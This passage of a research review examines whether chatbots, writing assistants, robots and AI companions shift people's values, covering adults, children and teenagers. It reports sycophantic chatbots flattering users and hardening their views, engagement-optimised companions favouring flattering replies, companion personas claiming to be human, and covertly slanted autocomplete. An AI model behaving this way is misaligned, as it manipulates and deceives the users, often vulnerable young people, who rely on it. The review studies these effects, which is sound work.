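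Immediately after the conversation, people who had used ChatGPT had moved 0.43 points further towards personal goals than the control group (d = 0.51). The difference was 0.38 points for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

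Some of the shift may have remained. With 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it could have missed a third of the original shift. The gap also narrowed partly because the control group's scores rose by 0.11 points between the second and third rounds, while scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27. Repeatedly answering questions about such dilemmas may push people slightly towards personal goals even without a chatbot.

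### What the control group rules out

The control group read AI-written text on the same screen, under the same "AI assistant" label, so neither the label nor the mere presence of AI text can explain the shift. The chatbot groups could also reply, which typically added 3.7 minutes to the round. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time.

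The content also differed, since a live chatbot could raise new considerations and the fixed text only restated those already in the dilemma. No group discussed the dilemma with a friend, so any conversation about what somebody stands to gain or lose might produce the same shift.

A single message from an AI can sometimes change beliefs nearly as much as a conversation. In an experiment on conspiracy theories, *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI reduced belief by 12.5 points more than the control condition, while a single tailored message reduced it by 10.3. However, that AI was arguing a case, and its message contained new information for each reader, unlike the fixed text in the values study.

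### Does the shift point towards Western individualism?

Audits find that models' answers resemble those of WEIRD populations, so a Western influence would be expected to move people towards personal goals. Rahman and colleagues consider this the most plausible starting point for an explanation. The three chatbots moved people in almost the same direction, which would make sense if the chatbots' makers had given them similar leanings.

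The details fit this explanation less well. Self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, accounted for the shift. If the chatbots had passed on a Western preference for making your own choices, the obvious value to rise would be self-direction, which belongs to openness to change. The researchers also compared the wording of the chatbots' replies and the advice, not the values in each, so there is no direct evidence linking the values a chatbot expressed to the change in its user's values.

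Nor did people stop caring about others. Before the researchers subtracted each person's average rating, scores for self-transcendence fell by 0.20 points at most.

Another possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. Flattery could make users of any culture more self-centred, but it is a less obvious explanation here because the dilemmas were someone else's.

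Repeating the experiment in India or Japan would help identify the cause. A Western influence should move people there further than Americans, whose opinions are already closer to the models' answers. If both groups moved equally, the cause would more likely be something about talking a decision through.

### A short shift can still meet a long decision

A change that fades within minutes does not count as value transmission, but it could still matter if it coincides with a decision. Rahman and colleagues point out that the values on a person's mind when they decide are the ones most likely to guide the choice. The Indian student could choose a degree just after a conversation and live with the result for years, even if her values returned to normal the same day.

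This is possible but has not been shown, because the researchers did not score whether the advice people wrote favoured the personal or the social option. They did find that participants borrowed from their conversations, since each person's advice resembled their own chatbot's messages more than those the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. But different people's advice did not become noticeably more alike.

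Participants' ratings of the chatbot's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did little to predict who had shifted. Together they explained 7.5% of the differences between people, which could be due to chance. Asking teenagers how much they trust a chatbot may therefore be a poor way to find out whether it influences them.

### Writing assistants that take a side

An autocomplete tool can influence its user's opinions more directly, because it supplies the words she uses to express them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

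People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in a given sentence as people who wrote alone. In a later survey question, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. Both assistants had small effects on answers to this question (d = 0.22 for the favourable one and 0.19 for the critical one).

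Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's side, so laziness doesn't explain all of the effect. Few noticed the slant, and even when the suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30% said they were unbalanced.

A Cornell University team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and including Jakesch followed this up with two experiments on a total of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, the assistant favoured standardised testing in schools, and its users ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than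 the suggestions.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. These users may differ from the others, but the result suggests that suggestions can shift a writer's opinion somewhat even when the writer doesn't accept them. The second experiment strengthened the evidence by recording participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance. The opinions of those who used the assistant moved towards its side, while those of the control group did not change.

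*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A pupil writing about school uniforms could agree with every suggestion and never think of the opposing arguments. But the study wasn't designed to establish cause, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments don't identify the mechanism either. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards.

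These assistants were far more one-sided than an ordinary one is likely to be. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave theirs a strong slant, and 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. The experiments therefore show that a biased writing tool can change attitudes, but they don't show how much everyday tools do so. They also don't show how long the change lasts, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only the short-term effect.

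### Whether warnings help

In the second Cornell experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have reduced the bias people pick up from AI in a different kind of task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which people classified simulated tissue samples as healthy or diseased, in most cases with an AI's recommendations. A warned person could check each recommendation against the picture, but there is no comparable way to check an argument for the death penalty.

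A chatbot that argues openly can also become less persuasive when users suspect it of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this from a survey experiment with Americans who talked to a model about economic misconceptions. Users who suspect bias can discount the chatbot's claims, but it is probably harder for them to discount autocompleted sentences that they partly wrote themselves. A label saying that a writing tool may be biased is therefore unlikely to protect pupils much.

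### Indian writers and American style

In the writing experiments described so far, researchers built an opinion into the model. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) instead tested GPT-4o with no instruction to favour any culture. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them wrote with suggestions from GPT-4o.

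The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indian writers accepted more suggestions than American writers did, and edited them more often.

The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists using cosine similarity. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. The AI's suggestions moved Indian essays toward unaided American essays (d = 0.22) more than they moved American essays toward unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12).

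The email task gave the clearest sign that the effect went beyond food choices such as pizza. A simple program could tell Indian emails from American ones 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% when they had suggestions. An email about leave mentions few festivals or dishes, so the program must have relied on subtler habits of writing. Grammar correction didn't seem to explain the drop, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

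The loss of detail is easiest to see in the essays on Diwali. One person who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any festival.

The similarity result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests, because the test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent when they come from only 118 people. One unusual writer therefore affects dozens of pairs. There is also too little data on people's choice of subject to prove much. Three Indians who had suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of those who didn't, while the share choosing Christmas hardly differed (13.9% and 12.5%).

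### Style is not the same as values

Someone who writes a blander paragraph about Diwali may still care about it just as much. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a short values questionnaire, but only once, after the writing, to check that the two nationalities differed. They did on eight of ten values. One of the two exceptions was self-direction, the value closest to what people usually mean by individualism, so the Indian participants showed no clear difference on it for an AI to reduce.

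Comparing the Indian participants who received suggestions with those who didn't would be an easy first test of whether their values changed too. With 36 people in one group and 24 in the other, it would detect only a large difference. A better test would measure values before the writing task and again some weeks later.

Changes in writing style could still lead to changes in values. The autocomplete experiments suggest that what people write can affect what they think, so a pupil who repeatedly describes her festivals in an outsider's terms might come to see them that way. Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility that preferences are changing but consider their evidence too weak to establish it. Even if pupils' values don't change, essays that all describe a generic celebration lose cultural detail, and a values questionnaire would not detect that loss.

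### Several conversations instead of one

Longer studies are more useful for judging whether any of this builds up. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations. Each person discussed the same subject with the same model every week (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics). After each conversation they rated, from 1 to 100, how convinced they remained of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

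People who began highly convinced mostly stayed that way, but they were more willing to say that the conversation had changed their views, especially if they trusted AI. The two answers can differ because a person can feel influenced without giving up her position.

The title is stronger than the design supports. The study had no comparison group without AI, and participants estimated their own opinion changes. They also first rated their conviction only after the first conversation, so the ratings would look just as stable if that conversation had shifted people and the later ones had kept them there.

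The set-up may also have made people harder to influence. In the early exchanges, the website offered ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which a teenager at home would have to think of herself. Only 814 of the 2,545 people the researchers invited completed all four weeks, so the results leave out those who lost interest.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied something closer to the advice young people ask for. They had 992 adults talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model with access to their earlier conversations, some used one given their answers to a long survey, and the rest used one with no information about them.

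Over the five days, people changed how close they felt to the model and how useful they found it. These changes depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had information about the user. The study did not measure values. Because every participant used a chatbot, getting used to the daily sessions could explain part of the change. But if familiarity makes people trust a chatbot more, they may give its later advice more weight than its early advice, an effect that a single-session experiment would miss.

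### Do small shifts fade or add up?

One reading of these results is that a conversation only brings certain values to mind for a while. The other is that each conversation leaves a trace, and that many traces eventually amount to a change. Both readings predict a shift straight after a conversation, so most of the experiments above can't distinguish them. They differ in what should happen later:

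| What researchers could measure | If shifts fade | If repetition makes them stick |
|---|---|---|
| Values just before each new conversation | Stay at the starting level | Move further over the weeks |
| Values after a month without the chatbot | Same as those of people who never used it | Still shifted |
| People assigned at random to use it more | No more lasting change than light users | More lasting change |
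| Dilemmas the user never discussed | No lasting effect | Some lasting effect |

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what remains between conversations. Suppose each one moves a user's score by 0.4 points, about the size of the shift in the values study, and that a share r of the total shift is left when the next one begins. After many conversations, her score just before a new one settles at this distance from where it started:

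0.4 × r / (1 − r)

The lasting change is only 0.04 points if a tenth remains each time, but 0.4 points, as large as the immediate effect, if half remains. The calculation assumes that every conversation has an equally strong effect in the same direction, which wouldn't happen in real use. A chat about photosynthesis may have no effect, and advice about a sick grandparent could shift the user towards duty.

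The little direct evidence on values suggests that effects fade rather than build up. In the values study, the difference between the groups was already close to zero in the third round, only minutes after the second. There is a stronger case that effects on attitudes build up, since about a third of the effect of a single persuasive conversation can last for a month. A student who talks to a chatbot every day would have much less time between conversations to return to their earlier attitudes.

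Values can also change for longer when an exercise deliberately targets them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. However, that exercise named the value it was meant to strengthen, which the chatbots in their own study were forbidden to do.

Some of the best evidence that repeated exposure has an effect comes from judgement tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, seeing a biased AI's answer each time. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased system later made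 the same kind of error without it. But a habit of reading faces is easier to train than a view of what matters in life, because people practise it hundreds of times in one sitting and have little reason to defend their old habit.

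## Experiments with children and teenagers

No known experiment has measured minors' moral, political or cultural views before and after they used a chatbot, though one may exist. For now, claims that chatbots change young people's values rest on studies of adults, such as Teng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues, and on experiments with children that tested something else.

In *Usability of the “Be Yourself” IA-powered, chatbot-based website* (2026), 74 Mexican pupils aged 11 to 15 used a chatbot that aims to prevent teenage pregnancy and covers subjects such as talking to parents. Seventy of them answered questions again two months later. The study reports how usable they found the chatbot, but not whether their views changed. It could have been the missing trial if it had included a comparison group and asked about family and relationships at each stage.

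Researchers have tested whether children believe what a machine tells them, go along with a group of robots, or copy a robot's behaviour. The results bear on whether children are more open to a machine's influence than adults are, or more sceptical of it.

### Ages three to five

Selective-trust experiments test how young children decide whom to believe. Typically, an informant gives the child several right answers or several wrong ones, then names an object the child has never seen. The researchers record whether the child accepts the name.

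In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) studied 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old, who each dealt with a voice assistant, a robot or a person. The children trusted machines that had been right and distrusted those that had been wrong, but they tended to trust people even after mistakes. Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans* summarises a study of three- to five-year-olds with a similar result. The younger children were more willing to believe an inaccurate human than an inaccurate robot, while the older ones distrusted both.

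Children may, however, trust a machine more than a person if it has not yet made a mistake. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a Chinese smart speaker and a woman give conflicting answers to 30 adults and 90 children aged four to six. Some participants asked for the names of made-up objects, and others asked about the customs of an invented ethnic group, such as what to wear to its festival. Children and adults generally favoured the speaker. Six-year-olds were keener to ask it than younger children were, and adults were keener still.

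Participants were slightly less willing to ask the speaker about customs than about objects (d = 0.14). In a second experiment, with adults and children aged three to five, participants no longer preferred the speaker when it gave wrong answers, although three-year-olds paid less attention to accuracy.

The festival questions are closer to culture than the other selective-trust tasks. But children could believe the speaker without giving up their own customs, so the task is more like learning a fact about foreigners than adopting their values.

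A machine can also affect young children's behaviour without telling them anything. In *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior*, Li, Liu and Pang (2025) counted how many stickers children shared. Three-year-olds shared an average of 3.59 when a robot was watching and 1.59 when nobody was. Five-year-olds shared 3.11 and 3.30 respectively, so the robot seemed to make little difference to them. The younger children probably shared more because they were being watched, rather than because they had become more generous.

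### Ages six to ten

The main evidence that children are more sceptical than adults comes from *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 168 American children aged four to seven and 168 adults played an online word game with either a robot or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, the player chose a name, and the screen showed who was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, the partner admitted the mistake, admitted it and apologised, or gloated about giving the wrong answer on purpose.

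The table shows how often players chose the partner's suggestion. The ranges cover the different partners and, after the first error, their different reactions.

| Point in the game | Children aged 4–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| After one wrong answer | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two wrong answers | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three wrong answers | 11–25% | 32–46% |

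Between the accurate and inaccurate parts of the game, the share of suggestions that players accepted fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. The drop among four- and five-year-olds did not differ clearly from that in either group.

The adults may have had little trust left in the partner. A player who ignored it and guessed among the three names would still pick its suggestion a third of the time, which is close to what many adults did by the end. The adults also played unsupervised, while an experimenter guided each child through the game, so some adults may have cared less about winning.

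The title also suggests a distrust of robots that the results don't really show. Overall, the children treated robot and human partners much alike, and the older ones trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman. They seem to have judged unreliable partners harshly in general. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have just started school take a word game more seriously because they are used to being judged on their answers.

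Slightly older children gave in to robots in a different task. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's test of peer pressure, using three small humanoid robots in place of the other people. Each participant heard the robots answer before saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but in 12 of the 18 rounds the robots all gave the same wrong one.

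The 22 British children aged seven to nine who sat with the robots made more mistakes in those 12 rounds than the 21 who did the task alone, and 74% of the wrong answers from the children with robots matched the robots' answers. In the other six rounds, when the robots were right, the children did no worse than those working alone, so distraction doesn't explain the mistakes. Adults made more errors when three other people gave wrong answers, but not when three robots did.

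Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human peers, so they can't say whether robots influence children as much as classmates would. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had set up the robots. Since the lines were easy to compare, a child could repeat the robots' answer without believing it. In Asch's original experiments, people who wrote their answers privately were more likely to resist the group.

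This result is consistent with the one from the word game. In that game, the child played with one partner and saw on the screen when the partner was wrong, whereas in the line task she had to disagree aloud with three robots that all gave the same answer. A private conversation with a chatbot involves less of this group pressure.

A third experiment is closer to values because it concerns generosity. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021), 61 children aged eight to ten took turns with a robot in four rounds of a game and could give away stickers after each round. Children who saw the robot give generously gave away more stickers than those who saw it give little. Every child played with a robot, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

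The generous robot also led children to think that more of their peers share. This belief may matter more than the number of stickers they gave away, because a child who thinks most others share has a reason to keep sharing when the robot is gone. But the children gave away stickers over four rounds of a game with the robot, which isn't enough to show that they had come to care more about generosity.

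### Ages eleven to fifteen

The experiments with young adolescents provide more evidence about which chatbots they like than about whether chatbots influence them. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations in which a chatbot comforts a pupil after classmates ignored the pupil's ideas. In the friendly version, the chatbot says that it cares and is always there to listen. In the plain version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings and describes what many students go through. Both versions encourage the pupil to talk to the group.

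Of the adolescents who liked at least one of the chatbots, 67% preferred the friendly one, 14% preferred the plain one and the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53% preferred the friendly one and 29% the plain one. Kim and colleagues say in one place that parents chose for their child and in another that they chose for themselves, so the difference between parents and adolescents may reflect protectiveness as well as age.

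On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the friendly chatbot higher on average for trust (3.95 against 3.64) and emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83). Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness ratings was not statistically significant. But that difference (4.29 against 3.88) was larger than the one for trust. It was probably not significant because of how the analysis adjusted for the participants' other characteristics. The adolescents may have had a better impression of the friendly chatbot in every respect.

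Adolescents who preferred the friendly style had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. If friendliness also makes advice more persuasive, the adolescents with the least support at home could be the most open to a chatbot's values. The study didn't test this, because the participants only read the conversations and both chatbots gave much the same advice. A simple extension would be to have each chatbot advise half the participants to speak up and the other half to keep the peace, then ask the adolescents what they would do themselves.

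Chinese pupils may relate to chatbots differently. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 153 middle-school students and interviewed some teenagers. The students had fairly high trust in chatbots, but mainly used them to find information and improve their writing, and did not regard them as friends. Those who coped better with setbacks trusted chatbots more.

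This does not necessarily contradict the American result, in which more anxious adolescents preferred the friendly chatbot, because trusting a study tool is different from wanting a sympathetic listener. Qiu and colleagues say their conclusions mostly concern trust in learning. Their survey also can't show whether a pupil who trusts a chatbot with her essay would accept its view of family duty.

Children of different ages may mean different things by trust. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did. Some deliberately built a chatbot that gave wrong answers and still called it trustworthy, because it did what they had built it to do. Older pupils associated trustworthiness with openness about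 a chatbot's limits. Only 39 of the pupils were over nine, so the age difference is tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that children's and teenagers' trust ratings measure the same thing.

### Ages sixteen and seventeen

The clearest case of teenagers giving up a view they already held comes from a maths lesson. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 Swedish students, aged 16.5 on average, solve a geometry problem with a talking robot head. The last step used a theorem the students had recently learned, which made one angle twice the size of another, but the robot insisted that it was four times the size. A researcher chose the robot's replies from a prepared list, so the students were not talking to a language model.

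All 22 students gave evidence during the session that they knew the correct method, 21 of them before the robot disagreed. But three accepted its answer immediately and 11 more did so after a debate, while eight held out. The robot had six fairly weak arguments, including that the angle looked four times as large and that it remembered the answer. One student who held out replied that an angle stays the same size however far out you draw its arc.

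The students who kept their answer throughout the debate differed in several ways from those who changed it. All figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Held out (8 students) | Changed during the debate (11 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of own maths ability | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Frequent use of AI assistants | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Preference for human-like robots | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Share of time looking at the task before the disagreement | 0.92 | 0.81 |
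| Trust in the robot's maths at the start | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The striking difference in AI use has at least two possible explanations. Regular users may have got into the habit of deferring to AI, or students who are less sure of their maths may use AI more and also be easier to persuade. Nineteen students are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and González-Oliveras and colleagues present all such patterns as ideas for later research. The two groups did not differ in their initial trust, which is another reason not to treat survey answers about trust as a measure of influence.

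Some students may have agreed just to finish the conversation, but most of those who changed their answer said afterwards that the robot had persuaded them. They said this before learning that it had been wrong on purpose. Nobody tested whether they still believed the wrong answer a week later. There was also no human partner for comparison, so a confident classmate might have persuaded just as many.

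In one experiment, though, teenagers followed an animated figure that urged caution but not one that urged risk. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, had 113 adolescents, about 17 on average, play a game in which each pump of a balloon can earn points or burst it. They played alone and with an on-screen figure that urged either caution or risk. With the cautious figure, the average number of pumps fell about 10%, from 1,158 to 1,042. With the figure that urged risk, it barely changed (1,204 alone and 1,202 with the figure). It made no difference whether the figure looked like a human or a robot.

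This result doesn't fit the idea that adolescents are easily persuaded to take risks. Di Dio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot got undergraduates to take more risks, so the teenagers were, if anything, harder to influence than older students. The comparison is loose because the undergraduates' robot was physically present, while the teenagers saw a figure on a screen. Playing alone may also have led the teenagers to test their limits, leaving less room for encouragement to have an effect.

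### Questions with no right answer

In all the experiments that tested influence, as in value transmission, a young person encounters a machine's claim or example and either goes along with it or doesn't. But most of the experiments didn't include a question on which people can reasonably disagree, such as whether a girl who asks a chatbot for advice should follow her own wishes or her parents'. An object in the word game has one correct name, and the Swedish students could check the robot's answer against a theorem.

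Young children stopped trusting machines after seeing them make mistakes. That scepticism is less reassuring when it comes to values, because a chatbot that always favours independence over family duty isn't making an obvious mistake. A pupil who catches it getting a date wrong might start to doubt its advice too, but none of these experiments tested whether children who distrust a machine's facts also distrust its values.

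Some evidence suggests that children treat the two kinds of question differently. Li and colleagues, who ran the smart-speaker experiment, cite a study by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch in which children's trust in voice assistants' factual answers rose with age, but almost all the seven- and eight-year-olds thought a human was a better source of personal information. If they feel the same way about personal dilemmas, a chatbot could become their main source of facts without much influence on their values. But those children were judging voice assistants, which couldn't discuss a dilemma the way current chatbots can.

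The experiments were also short. The word game took about ten minutes and the maths session six to eleven, so neither resembles months of conversation with the same chatbot. Many of the experiments used robots with faces or bodies. These may put more pressure on a child than text on a phone, or the child may see them as toys.

Only three of the experiments compared how children and adults respond to a machine's answers, and their results conflict. Adults were keener than children to consult the smart speaker and lost less trust in a partner that made mistakes, which suggests that children are more sceptical. But children gave in to the three robots and adults did not, which suggests the opposite. The oldest child in any of these comparisons was nine.

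For teenagers, there is no such comparison. Fourteen of 22 students abandoned a correct answer, but their age may not be the reason. Adults who had recently learned the same theorem might have done so too, and chatbots have shifted adults' opinions on hundreds of political issues.

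## Studies of AI companions: long trials, conversation records and scripted tests

Most of the experiments with children and teenagers took less time than a school lesson, whereas a teenager can talk to the same AI companion every evening for a year. She could therefore be exposed to the model's values far more often. But companions also tend to agree with their users, and a chatbot that agrees with a teenager repeats her own values rather than its maker's. So far, there is better evidence that agreeable chatbots strengthen people's existing beliefs than that companions teach them new ones.

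### What makes a companion different

Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) describes companion apps as artificial personas with customisable personalities and long-term memory. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) adds constant availability and "affective mirroring", which roughly means responding in kind to the user's emotions.

A companion app usually gives its model memory by saving notes on earlier conversations and placing those that seem relevant before the user's new message. The model then replies to the notes and the message together. If the Indian student wrote in March that her parents never listen, the model may receive that sentence again in June, when she asks about leaving her engineering degree, but it won't have her parents' side of the story.

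A persona can carry values that come from neither the user nor the company that trained the model. On Character.ai, for example, users write many of the characters. A persona can even override basic facts, such as whether the companion is human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companions in November 2026 whether they were human. One Character.ai character answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it was "quite human". A character on a different app, Nastia, said it was not.

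Some companion apps also select replies that keep people talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used records from the app Chai to train a second model that scores how engaging a reply is likely to be. The chatbot then drafted several replies and rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer. The persuasion training in the 707-issue study used a similar method, but the score there predicted a change of opinion. If flattery keeps people talking, a system like Chai's will favour flattering replies even if nobody intended it.

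The difference between companions and ordinary assistants is shrinking. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) point out that mainstream assistants now also offer memory and adjustable personalities. Their report, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism.

### How far mirroring protects the user's own values

An invented example shows how mirroring can reduce a companion's influence without eliminating it. Suppose the student's view is at 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the model would normally give advice at 4. If the companion moves its advice 80% of the way towards her view, the advice is at 4 − 0.8 × (4 − 2) = 2.4. If each conversation then moves her view 5% of the way to the advice, she shifts by 0.02 points per conversation, compared with 0.10 without mirroring.

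Small shifts could still add up with daily contact. Each conversation leaves this share of the gap between her and the model's usual advice:

1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.99

After 100 conversations, about 37% of the gap would be left (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and she would have moved from 2 to about 3.3. Mirroring would therefore slow transmission a great deal, but only complete mirroring would stop it. This calculation assumes that nothing fades between conversations, but in the values study by Rahman and colleagues, most of the shift had gone within minutes.

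Real conversations suggest that at least one assistant is far from fully mirroring its users' values. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed about 308,000 conversations with Claude that involved some subjective judgement. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of them, reframed those values in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Claude resisted mostly when users asked for something unethical, so Anthropic's own values are easiest to see in those conversations.

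Claude may support a user who values honesty because its training already favours honesty, so its support doesn't prove mirroring. To detect mirroring, researchers would need to see the same model support opposite values when different users express them. Claude's figures probably don't apply to companion apps either, because Claude is an assistant and accommodated users less than any of the other nine systems did in ISD's tests.

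Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot was ten times more likely to respond affirmatively than critically. Many of those replies presumably confirmed harmless remarks. OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o in 2025 is a clearer sign of the problem, because it followed concerns that the model's agreeableness was reinforcing harmful beliefs.

### Agreement that strengthens beliefs

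*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. After a brief conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed and thought it unbiased, but they saw the one that disagreed as highly biased.

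Such a chatbot can push a user away from its maker's opinions. If an American company's companion chatbot agrees with a boy who thinks that women should not work, he may end up further from typical American opinion than he was before. This would change his beliefs, but it would not be value transmission.

Agreeing with the user also favors some cultural values over others. When the student describes a quarrel with her parents, a companion that sides with her supports personal choice over family duty, even if its maker has no view on the matter. If her mother described the same quarrel to the same app, it might support duty instead. Teenagers probably complain about their parents more often than they defend them, so a companion that always agreed would give them mostly individualist advice. Survey researchers could easily mistake the result for Western influence.

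Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing how a companion responds to a teenager who wants to obey her parents while her friends urge her to rebel. A sycophantic companion would support her wish to obey, whereas one with an individualist lean would question it. No published trial seems to have done this.

### Trials lasting weeks

Several trials have followed adults long enough to see a relationship with a chatbot develop. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

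People who used ChatGPT more were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial usually provides, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more.

In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead changed the chatbot's character, adjusting the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Their trials had 3,532 participants in total and included a month of repeated use. Over the month, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. There was no clear benefit to their mental or social wellbeing.

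Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a smaller trial for *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to talk to the companion app Replika or to play word games without AI for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships afterwards.

None of these trials measured moral, political or cultural values as a main outcome. The closest result is from Kirk and colleagues, who found that a month of exposure changed people's beliefs about whether AI can be conscious. This shows that a belief can shift over weeks of use, but the belief was about the chatbot itself, a subject on which participants had unusual new experience.

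The gap reflects what people worry about. A brief on boys and young men by AIBM (2025), an American research institute, lists the risks of companions as displaced friendships, warped expectations of intimacy, emotional dependence and exposure to manipulation. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) brings together the regulator's research on companions and considers what they could mean for online safety. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommends that Britain's AI Security Institute collect long-term data on companion use, possibly through controlled experiments.

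Such a trial could also measure values by having participants rate Schwartz's short portraits, which takes a few minutes, at the start, at the end and a month later. With 981 people split into two equal groups, a trial would usually detect a difference of about d = 0.18. That is roughly a third of the shift Rahman and colleagues measured straight after one conversation with ChatGPT, so even a modest lasting effect should show up.

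### Ten chatbots and 1,800 replies

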